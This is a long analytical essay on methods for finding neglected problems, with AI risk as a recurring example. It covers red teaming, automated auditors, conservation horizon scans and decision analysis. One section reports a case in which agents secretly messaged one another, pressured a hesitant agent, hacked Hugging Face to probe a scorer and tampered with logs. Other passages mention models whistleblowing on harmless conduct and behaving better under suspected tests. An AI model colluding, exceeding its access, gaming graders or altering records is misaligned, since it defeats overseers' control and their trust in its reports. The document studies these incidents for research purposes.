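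A database can also give a rough idea of what is missing from it. The method comes from Turing and Good, two of the people who warned early about machines taking control. They had worked together on breaking codes during the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. Suppose a database holds 400 reports, sorted by type of harm, and 28 of them are the only report of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new type is

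28 / 400 = 7%

This is because 28 of the 400 reports would each be new to someone who had seen only the other 399. If the next report resembles those already in the database, it should have about a 28 in 400 chance of being new.

This assumes that reports arrive independently, from a fixed range of harms, and that editors sort them consistently. AI incident reports don't meet these conditions:

- Journalists copy one another. If 200 of the 400 reports merely repeated others about the same events, removing them would raise the estimate to at least 14%.
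- The systems change. A company can release a product that causes a kind of harm no earlier product could.
- The number of types depends on who does the sorting. If an editor merged most of the rare types into broader ones and left only eight single reports, the estimate would fall to 2%, though nothing in the world had changed.
- People report only some types of harm, and the estimate covers only those.

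The estimate also gives a rare trivial fault the same weight as a rare catastrophe. It is useful mainly as a warning that a long list can still be far from complete.

Short news reports seldom explain why an AI system misbehaved. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has proposed that outside researchers investigate serious cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the researchers would find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether separate copies of a model colluded, and whether a particular training run reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so few incidents would get one.

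### Red teaming with no fixed targets

In open-ended red teaming, the organisers ask testers to find anything harmful or strange. The organisers record every attempt and sort the results into categories afterwards, so that the categories come from what the testers found. Any result that fits no existing category goes to someone with the time to follow it up.

In 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 attempts by 324 people to make its models misbehave. The testers largely chose which harms to try to elicit. They drew out insults and violent content, as well as subtler harms such as help with dishonest but non-violent behaviour. But about 80% of the attempts came from roughly 50 testers. An exercise with hundreds of participants may therefore reflect the ideas of a few dozen, so organisers should probably count how many different people produced each finding. They could also cap the number of attempts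 per person, though they would lose some of the most persistent testers' work.

Companies rarely promise to do this kind of testing, as their scores on unknown risks showed. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many lack even a thorough list of known misuses to start from.

Red teamers usually play attackers for an hour or so. This helps them find out what a malicious user could get from a model, but they are much less likely to notice what happens to an ordinary user who likes the chatbot and comes back every evening. An organiser could ask some of them to play that user, but they would still have to guess how the user changes over time.

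### AI models as auditors

AI models can run far more tests than people can. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates this testing. A person writes a short instruction, such as "Find out whether the model will deceive its employer." An auditor model invents a situation, simulates the people and software in it, and talks with the model under test for many turns. A judge model then scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

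Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models tried to report a company to outsiders for wrongdoing even when what it did was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A person testing by hand could have discovered this, but might not have thought to try such a harmless example.

Researchers can test such auditors by planting a problem and checking whether the auditors find it. In July 2025 Anthropic reported a test on a model that it had trained to have a hidden objective. A single AI auditor identified the objective in 13% of attempts. When another model combined the findings of many auditors working in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures probably overstate how well the method would find overlooked problems, because people had already thought of the planted one and the auditors knew there was something to find.

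People still write the starting instructions and choose the list of qualities the judge scores each transcript against. An auditor trained on much the same text as its target may also treat the same behaviour as normal. Some models write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test, and they may behave better when they infer this. Petri's judge could be told to note anything odd that its list doesn't cover, which would take little extra work.

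### What 1,200 agents did together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could perform cybersecurity tasks. It ran them as agents, AI systems that work through many steps without supervision, and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

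The incident began with tasks that agents couldn't solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

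Cheating by AI models was a familiar problem, but organised cheating was much less familiar. One agent that arrived about ten hours after the board began became a coordinator and, while active, issued roughly a tenth of all assignments. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little time left and persuading them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the group. METR thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone.

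The agents also changed one another's behaviour. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

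The test measured whether an agent could complete its own task. If OpenAI had run the same agents one at a time, it would have seen some of them cheat, but they would have had no group to join. Even 30,000 such runs could not have revealed the group behaviour, and the formula for rare events would not have applied, because it requires that each run could show the behaviour. To look for group behaviour, testers have to put many agents in the same environment, including agents with different tasks and no reason to meet, and examine what they do collectively.

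OpenAI's own records contained evidence of unauthorised communication before the attack, but nobody had looked for it. When staff later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, they found that the more serious kinds had risen sharply as training went on. OpenAI's technical report says that the company trains models to work together through an official tool, and that it believes the models carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off.

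These accounts have limits. METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact their report. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI models that they describe as often unreliable. For example, one automated search found that at least 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

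The two reports also differ on whether agents managed to alter those records. METR found small alterations, apparently made as tests, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two may be referring to different logs, but the disagreement matters to anyone who relies on observation, because an altered record can hide anything else an agent did.

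### Warnings that staff had already seen

OpenAI had several chances to notice the message board before July's attack:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports, on-call staff decided that the test could continue.
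- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity crashed the service that held the board. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages.
- **7–8 July:** The tests resumed, and agents set up a new board within about a day.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely culprits until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

So people at OpenAI had seen the behaviour at least twice. But the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the board or understand what communication between the agents meant. They seem to have treated the crash as a security fault, which they largely fixed. The delay resembles the one over the ozone hole, when different groups each held part of the evidence, except that here all the parts were inside one company.

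OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company had by then studied the incident closely and knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that the system would catch a different unexpected problem.

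A change to OpenAI's procedures may help more. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI will have to interrupt some experiments as a result. The rule also applies only to behaviour that a monitor already rates as severe, so it probably would not have covered a note asking for a missing file.

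### Problems that leave nothing to watch yet

Observation works badly for slow harms such as dependence on chatbots, and it can't be used on systems that don't exist yet. Its results also depend on which model researchers happen to test. Emergent misalignment was weak or absent in many of the smaller models that researchers later tried. If the group that discovered it had used one of those, they might have asked the same odd question, received a harmless answer and not investigated further.

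Today's systems may also be unusually easy to watch. In the cases METR examined, agents that discussed tampering with their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and their written reasoning never mentioned fooling people. They made little effort to hide that reasoning. A more capable system that did hide it would give observers much less evidence. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess about future systems that can't be confirmed or ruled out by testing today's models.

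## Finding problems by pooling the judgement of people and AI models

Someone who searches alone can find only what they think of or look at. A group knows more, but its members tend to defer to senior colleagues and to talk about subjects everyone has already heard of. Conservation scientists have spent nearly twenty years refining a procedure that reduces both tendencies, and have since checked what became of the first problems they found.

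### How a horizon scan works

In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union soon adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became clear only much later. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, thought they might have foreseen the problem if they had looked for it. In 2009 he organised the first of a series of yearly horizon scans, in which a panel collects, scores and discusses little-known issues that may become important.

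The scans use a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts judge something privately, discuss it and then judge it again. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe how the 17th scan worked:

1. **Collecting.** Each of the 26 panel members submitted two to five issues that were new or little known and might affect conservation within five to ten years. To find them, the panel consulted about 700 other people. This produced 96 issues.
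2. **Screening.** The organisers dropped six issues about current funding and merged duplicates, which left 88.
3. **Private scoring.** Members scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. They received the list in three different orders, so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same issues.
4. **Shortlisting.** The organisers converted the scores to ranks and kept the highest-ranked issues. They set aside any that more than 55% of the panel had already heard of, but members could argue for bringing an issue back. This left 35.
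5. **Research.** Each member looked into four or five of these, none of which they had submitted themselves.
6. **Discussion and rescoring.** At a workshop in September 2025, the panel discussed each issue and scored it again. The organisers revealed the ranking only at the end, and the top 15 went into the published list.

Private scoring lets a junior member disagree with a famous one. The research step ensures that someone with no stake in an issue has read about it before the discussion. In an earlier scan, *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues*, Sutherland, Atkinson and colleagues also assigned members issues outside their own expertise. The exercise's annual budget was only £9,000 in 2019, though that presumably doesn't include the panel's time.

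The organisers now use the median (the middle value) instead of the mean, which limits the influence of any one member. If five members rank an issue 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 88th, its mean rank is about 21 but its median is 5. But the median can also exclude a problem that only one member understands. If she ranks it 1st and the others rank it 60th, 65th, 70th and 80th, its median is 65, and the panel won't discuss it unless she asks for it back. The first panel reprieved six issues in this way, and the 2026 panel reprieved one. Anyone looking for illegible problems should probably reprieve more issues.

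The novelty rule also excludes problems that are well known but neglected. Pandemics could not have made the list before COVID-19, because everyone on the panel knew about them, yet governments had largely failed to prepare. In *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signs of a known issue. The yearly scans are mainly exploratory, so they are of little help with such problems.

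### What became of the first fifteen topics

The first scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues), chose 15 topics from 61 candidates. The chosen topics included microplastics, lab-grown meat, lionfish invading the Atlantic, and volcanoes that might break through thinning ice. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) looked for each topic in scientific papers and the news, and examined how far 12 conservation organisations had become involved in it.

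| Development after ten years | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five most successful topics included microplastics, laboratory meat and the use of mobile phones to monitor the environment. Another topic, a change in the bacteria that remove nitrogen from coastal waters, did not grow in importance. Sediment in a bay in Rhode Island had started releasing nitrogen instead of removing it, and the panel suggested the same might be happening in other estuaries. The share of organisations working on a topic rose for nine of the 15 topics and fell for six.

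Eleven successes out of 15 may be less impressive than it looks. Eight of the nine reviewers had helped write the original list. The reviewers also judged success partly by publicity, so they counted laboratory meat as a major topic although nobody could yet buy it. The published results don't cover what happened to the 46 candidates the panel rejected. If two-thirds of those also became important, the scoring added very little, but if only a tenth did, it worked extremely well. Somebody could still check this using the original list of candidates, which would test the scoring better than the success rate alone.

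Success is easier to claim when a topic is vague. The 2016 scan listed artificial superintelligence, and in its review ten years later the panel says that it has developed rapidly. Its evidence is mostly that conservationists now use AI to identify species, sort recordings and make maps, none of which is close to superintelligence. The panel did well to raise AI so early, but a topic that broad would have been hard to get wrong. Sutherland and Ockendon themselves say that specific issues, such as the lionfish, work best.

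A forecast can also be useful if the problem never occurs, because the warning may have helped prevent it. The 2016 list included unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreated, and an agreement to prevent it for at least 16 years took effect in 2021. Nobody can tell whether the scan contributed to the agreement. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that the scans should be judged on whether they leave people better prepared. That is reasonable, but preparedness is much harder to measure than whether a forecast came true.

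Putting a problem on a list does not ensure that anyone works on it. Another group of conservationists drew up 100 priority questions, and the *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some questions considered highly relevant had received few review articles in the following decade. Many of these were about fresh water, the influence of social structures, or whether conservation measures work.

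### Surveys of AI experts

AI safety does not seem to have an established yearly scan of this kind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a partly similar exercise in 2025, asking 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. Areas near the top included how new abilities emerge as models grow, tests for deception, and the monitoring of AI agents. Such a survey can show which known problems experts think deserve more effort, but it is poorly suited to finding problems missing from the list, because the organisers drew up the list in advance.

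Another survey from 2025, by Severin Field, asked 111 AI experts which safety concepts they had heard of. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Safety researchers had been writing about this since 2008, but under the conservation panel's 55% rule it would still have counted as little known among these experts. A panel on AI risks would therefore need to ask people in several professions how familiar they are with a problem and record each profession's answers separately, since a problem familiar in one may be new to another.

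### Prizes and open calls

A prize can reach people whom the members of a panel would not think to ask. In 2022 Open Philanthropy offered $25,000 for the best essay that proposed a new area for it to fund or answered one of its questions, with three further prizes of $15,000. The contest covered global health and wellbeing, and entrants did not need to be experts. In *Cause Exploration Prizes*, Smith reports more than 150 good-faith entries, each of which also earned $200.

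The top prize went to Ben Stewart's essay on organophosphate pesticides and other chemicals that damage the nervous system. A second-prize essay dealt with violence against women and girls. Toxicologists and campaigners had worked on these problems for decades, so neither was strictly a discovery. The essays drew one large funder's attention to problems that other people already knew well, and most prizes for new causes will probably do the same.

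Outsiders can't easily judge the contest's results because Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published which entries led to grants, or whether it would have made those grants anyway. The organisers gave prizes to entries that engaged well with their questions, so winning did not mean that Open Philanthropy had decided to fund the work. The contest also had other aims, including finding people who might be good to hire. The organisers described it as a trial and did not know whether they would repeat it.

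Essay prizes favour people who can already explain a problem well. Someone with only a gut feeling that something is wrong has nothing to submit. An organiser could reserve some smaller awards for half-formed observations and pay someone to interview the people who sent in the most puzzling ones.

AI companies have used prizes to find faults in particular models. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download, and made novelty one of the judging criteria. But it also suggested what to look for, including deception and cheating on tests. These suggestions probably helped newcomers get started while also steering them towards faults OpenAI already had in mind.

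### Problems that people have no words for

Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the mid-1970s because a senior professor kept making sexual advances and touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had quit. She had no name for what had happened, so she gave personal reasons, and officials turned down her claim. Later she met other women with similar stories, and in 1975 they and their supporters settled on the term "sexual harassment".

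In her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this case an example of hermeneutical injustice. This occurs when people cannot make sense of an important part of their experience, or explain it to others, because people like them have had too little say in forming the concepts everyone uses. Wood knew that something was wrong but lacked a concept for it. Her employer and the benefits office lacked the concept too, but they didn't suffer for it.

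Some of the users and relatives who wrote to Østergaard about chatbots and delusions may have been in a similar position. Before newspapers began writing about "AI psychosis" in 2025, a man whose wife believed a chatbot was revealing secrets to her had no obvious term to search for and no easy way to find other families. The label is imprecise, since many of these people had delusions without other symptoms of psychosis, but it helped them find one another.

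By Fricker's reasoning, a form for reporting harm that makes people choose from a list of known harms puts them in Wood's position. It is better to ask what happened, what has changed since they began using the system, and what they found hard to explain to other people. Someone can then read the answers together, look for recurring experiences, and name them only afterwards.

Outsiders can also help because they have different training. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online with a cash reward after failing to solve them internally. People were more likely to submit a winning solution the further the problem lay from their own field. The problems had already been stated by somebody else, so the result may not fully apply to finding new ones. But it suggests that a panel should include a few people whose expertise seems irrelevant.

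Conservation panels have found this hard to arrange. Only a little over 10% of the people consulted for the 2026 scan came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, although much of the world's wildlife is elsewhere. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* argues for separate national scans because the issues and possible responses vary from place to place. However, *Ten Years On* found little sign that panel members' expertise determined which topics they chose over ten years of scans, perhaps because they consulted so many other people.

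People affected by AI can be wrong about causes, for instance if they blame a chatbot for the loneliness that led them to use it. They also can't report harm from AI systems that don't exist yet, so consulting them will tend to bring up present harms more than future ones.

### How many problems are on neither list

To estimate how many problems two independent lists have both missed, a searcher can borrow a calculation that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

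Suppose one team lists 40 problems caused by AI and another lists 30, and 12 problems appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 problems, or 40%. If it found 40% of all problems too, then its 40 problems are 40% of the total, so

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different problems, so about 42 are on neither list. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 65 to 130, even if all the assumptions hold.

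The most important assumption is that one team finding a problem doesn't change the chance that the other team finds it too. In practice, both teams have probably read the same papers, and both will tend to notice the obvious problems. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. As an extreme example, suppose there are another 100 problems that neither team could have thought of because everyone on both teams has the same training. The teams' lists would be unchanged, with 12 problems in common, and the formula would still give 100. The true total would be 200, with 142 problems missing from both lists instead of 42.

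The estimate can also be too high. If the teams agree in advance that one will look at technical faults and the other at social effects, their lists will have few problems in common. Somebody also has to decide whether "emotional dependence" on one list is the same problem as "overreliance" on the other. If a lenient judge counted 20 matches instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 60, with only 10 problems missing from both lists.

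Shared blind spots are hard to avoid, so it makes sense to treat the estimate as a minimum and to choose teams that differ as much as possible. A list from machine learning researchers and one from psychiatric nurses would probably give a more accurate estimate than lists from two AI companies.

The 2026 conservation scan suggests that a single panel can miss many candidates. Only three pairs among the 90 submissions within its scope were similar enough to merge, so the other 84 had no close match. The Good–Turing method therefore gives a chance of 84/90, or about 93%, that the next submission would have been new. The panel had asked for obscure issues, and many of the missing ones would no doubt be trivial, but another 26 people could probably have produced a very different list.

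### Whether language models widen the search

AI models can read far more than any panel of experts. *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) used AI to help extract more than 8,000 research gaps from 87 key sources. Experts then condensed these into 127 questions and judged that existing and planned EU-funded research substantially addressed only 27% of them. AI is useful here because it helps gather problems that are scattered across many documents. But the gaps came from published work, so somebody had already noticed most of them.

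Researchers have also tested whether models can think of new ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers to write or review ideas for research on language models. Reviewers who did not know the source rated a model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. In 2025 the same group had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers judged the finished projects, the scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, enough to erase their lead. Some of the appeal of an original-looking idea may therefore come from its being untested.

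Models also repeat themselves. When the Stanford group had a model generate 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct. Asking several models helps less than one might expect. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

The same thing can happen to people who use a model. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) analysed experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of the people using ChatGPT independently gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". When everyone in a group consults the same model, each person's ideas can be better even though the group produces a narrower range of ideas.

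This would also distort the two-list estimate. If both teams ask the same model for suggestions, their lists will overlap more, and the formula will give a total only slightly higher than the number of problems they have already found.

AI models have found individual faults that people had missed. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 model had discovered a previously unknown flaw in the file-sharing code of the Linux operating system. He had been running the model repeatedly to see whether it could find a different flaw he already knew about. The new flaw was of a familiar type, and Heelan could confirm it by studying the code. In automated tests of AI models, testers can likewise check whether a model really did what an auditor reports.

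It is harder to find a clear case in which a model was the first to name an important new *kind* of problem. Models learn from what people have written about AI risk, so a suggestion that surprises the user may already be in print. Users may also develop a model's suggestion and forget where it came from. Claims about the long-term effects of AI also take longer to confirm than flaws in a program. The conservation panel discovered that someone had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues for its 2026 scan. It examined both more strictly than the rest, and neither reached the final 15. This is weak evidence about the quality of the ideas, because even without the extra scrutiny, two issues picked at random from the 35 on the shortlist would both have missed the final list about a third of the time. It is also unclear whether the AI thought of the issues or only wrote them up.

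The published experiments mostly used models from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. A fairer test would be to ask a model whose training data ends on a known date for overlooked problems, then compare its answers with the problems people recognised in the following year or two. A panel of experts could make its own list on the same date. The testers would have to count the wrong suggestions as well as the right ones, because a model that lists 10,000 problems will almost certainly include some that turn out to matter.

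The easiest step is for panel members to write their own lists before they consult a model, so that it adds to their ideas without replacing them. They should also record which suggestions came from a model and hide the source from the people who score the suggestions. After a few years, the organisers could check whether the model's suggestions had turned out better or worse than the panel members' own.

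## Deciding whether an overlooked problem deserves work

Most problems that nobody works on probably deserve to be left alone. People worry about many things, but few of those worries are well founded, and the serious ones tend to attract someone to work on them eventually. So anyone who finds a neglected problem should suspect that others have seen it too and had a good reason to move on. One commenter expected many entries on a list of neglected alignment problems to be "neglected for good reason", and was probably right about the typical entry.

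How strong this suspicion should be depends on who would have gained by looking. Thousands of people would have a reason to find a fault in accounting software that cost its users money, so a lack of complaints is fairly good evidence that no such fault exists. The lack of alarming studies on leaded petrol was much weaker evidence that it was safe, because the companies that sold the additive paid for the research for 40 years.

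### Four checks

The quickest way to rule out a bad candidate is to check whether someone competent has already examined and rejected it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it wouldn't, and a 1946 report that Teller co-wrote calculated that the burning gas would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Anyone with the same fear today can check the calculation. A rejection is much weaker evidence if it comes without reasons or addresses a different claim. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in the 1920s had seven months to look for illness in adult workers, so it could say almost nothing about children who breathed small doses for years.

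The searcher should also be able to describe the mechanism by which the cause leads to harm, in steps that other people can test separately. The mechanism has to operate in the setting the searcher is concerned about. In the 1970s, for example, researchers found that large doses of the sweetener saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and from 1977 the United States required warning labels. Later work traced the tumours to features of rat urine that humans don't share, and Congress dropped the labels in 2000.

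A third check is to ask what people would observe if the worry were false. If the person raising the worry can't name any result that would reduce it, nobody else can investigate it either. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven would create a strange form of matter that consumed the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. For chatbots and delusions, a reassuring result would be that patients with a history of psychosis did no worse after they began using a chatbot than similar patients who never used one.

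Finally, some real problems can wait until better tools exist. This was the argument for leaving philosophical questions to future AI systems, provided that people can still correct those systems. Waiting is a mistake if the harm becomes permanent or the evidence disappears before the tools arrive. To measure deskilling, for example, researchers need people who don't yet rely on chatbots, and such people are getting harder to find. Robert Kehoe had the same difficulty when he looked for villagers without lead in their bodies. Researchers could collect the baseline now and analyze it later.

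### How much an advantage neglect gives

A neglected problem has one real advantage, which is that early money usually goes further. A common assumption is that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the budget does the same amount of good. If *x* is the yearly spending on a problem and *V* stands for how grave and tractable it is, then

good done = V × ln(x)

and one extra dollar adds V / x. Take two problems that are equally grave and tractable, one with $1 million a year and one with $200 million. An extra dollar does 200 times as much good on the first. The advantage shrinks for larger grants, because the money itself makes the problem less neglected.

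| Extra money | Good done on the neglected problem, compared with the crowded one |
|---|---|
| $1 | 200 times |
| $1 million | 139 times |
| $10 million | 49 times |
| $100 million | 11 times |

Three doubts that are not unusual for an obscure problem can together cancel even the full factor of 200. Suppose the neglected problem has a 10% chance of being real, would be a tenth as tractable as the other one, and has a 50% chance of being solved by somebody else anyway. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1/200.

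The logarithmic rule is also least reliable for problems that have received almost no funding, which are the ones a searcher most wants to assess. As spending approaches zero, the formula makes the next dollar infinitely valuable, which is absurd. The first money spent on a new problem often goes to working out what the question is, training people and trying methods that fail, so returns may rise for a while before they start to fall.

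### Why the top of the list disappoints

Someone who scores 100 candidate problems and picks the one with the highest score will usually find it less valuable than they estimated. Scores contain errors, and the highest score is more likely than most to be an overestimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The standard correction pulls each estimate towards the average:

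corrected estimate = r × estimate + (1 − r) × prior mean

The prior mean is the score the searcher would expect from a typical candidate before examining this one. The reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences rather than error. Suppose a candidate scores 10, the prior mean is 1, and the reliability is 0.2, a plausible value for a guess about a problem nobody has studied. The corrected estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. A well-studied problem with a score of 4, a reliability of 0.8 and the same prior mean has a corrected estimate of 3.4, so it should rank higher.

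This correction assumes that values follow a bell curve, and the importance of problems may not. Perhaps 98 candidates out of 100 are worth nothing and the other two are enormously important. Then 2.8 would describe none of them well, though it might still be a reasonable estimate of expected value. The searcher would learn more by finding out which kind this candidate is than by refining its score. Better evidence raises *r*, so a little research on an uncertain candidate can change its rank a lot, in either direction.

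### When a small chance is worth a look

A problem with only a 2% chance of being serious can still justify a cheap investigation. Suppose a full research programme costs $1 million and prevents $6 million of harm if the problem is serious, while a brief investigation costs $20,000. If the investigation always gave the right answer, it would have a 2% chance of leading to a net gain of $5 million. Its expected gain would be $100,000, five times its cost.

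Real investigators make mistakes. Suppose that a funder considers 1,000 such candidates, 20 of them serious, and that the short look correctly passes 12 of the serious ones and wrongly passes 49 (5%) of the harmless ones. The funder could then pay outside critics $50,000 per candidate to examine the 61 that passed. In the last row below, the critics keep 10 of the 12 serious problems and wrongly keep 10 of the 49 harmless ones.

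| What the funder does | Serious problems funded | Harmless problems funded | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds everything | 20 | 980 | −$880 million |
| Short look that is always right | 20 | 0 | +$80 million |
| Realistic short look, then funds what passes | 12 | 49 | −$9 million |
| Realistic short look, then outside critique | 10 | 10 | +$17 million |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a searcher shouldn't go straight from a promising first look to a large project. When serious problems are this rare, most candidates that pass a fairly good test are harmless. Here only 12 of the 61 candidates that pass the short look, about 20%, are serious. The critique wrongly rejects two serious problems, but it removes so many false alarms that the overall result changes from a loss to a gain.

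### How common false alarms are

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects histories of ignored warnings, but its second volume, published in 2013, also covers false alarms. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that others had called false alarms. They accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and a fungal disease of American maize called southern corn leaf blight. In the other cases, they concluded that the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, governments had never regulated the supposed danger, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another. They argued that fear of false alarms is misplaced and shouldn't stop governments from taking precautions.

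Four out of 88 is under 5%, but that figure is very weak evidence of how many obscure worries are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner started from examples in other people's arguments about precaution, not from a sample of warnings. They also counted a case only if a government had regulated the danger and the regulation later proved unnecessary. A false warning that everyone ignored could not qualify, and most of the bad ideas a searcher meets will be of that kind. Some of the unsettled cases may yet prove false too. The review is still decent evidence that critics of precaution had used weak examples.

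To measure that, someone would need a list of warnings recorded before anyone knew how they would turn out. The first conservation scan comes closer to such a list, and three of its 15 topics had not emerged ten years later. But a panel had chosen those 15 from a longer list, so the failure rate for raw suggestions is presumably higher.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratory tests found a swine flu virus that resembled the one then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and further tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers at the base. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress made the government liable for injuries it caused. Vaccination began on 1 October.

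No pandemic came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a condition in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Some of the patients died, and later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

The original worry was reasonable. A new virus had spread between people, and a similar one seemed to have killed tens of millions. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the episode for the government, reported in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that the experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but never compared their figures. Even 2% could have justified making the vaccine. The greater mistake was deciding in March to make it and, at the same time, to give it to everyone. Officials could have stockpiled it and waited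 to see whether the virus appeared outside the base.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked what new data would make his colleagues change their minds about mass vaccination. He never got an answer, according to Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986). If the committee had agreed in the spring that a summer without further cases would count against the programme, officials would have found it much easier to stop in September.

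### The argument that nobody can tell what helps

The calculations above all need some estimate of how much good the work would do. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates an argument he first published in 2025, which implies that people who care equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times, can't make such estimates. It has three premises:

1. **A standard for preferring one action.** To be justified in preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A isn't enough unless there is reason to think the rule tracks those consequences.
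2. **A limit on comparison.** If someone's picture of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect that A's value would come out higher than B's, lower or equal. The two are then incomparable. Writing down a precise number anyway, or forcing a best guess, would be arbitrary.
3. **A claim about the present.** Because of unawareness, everyone's picture of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

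It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

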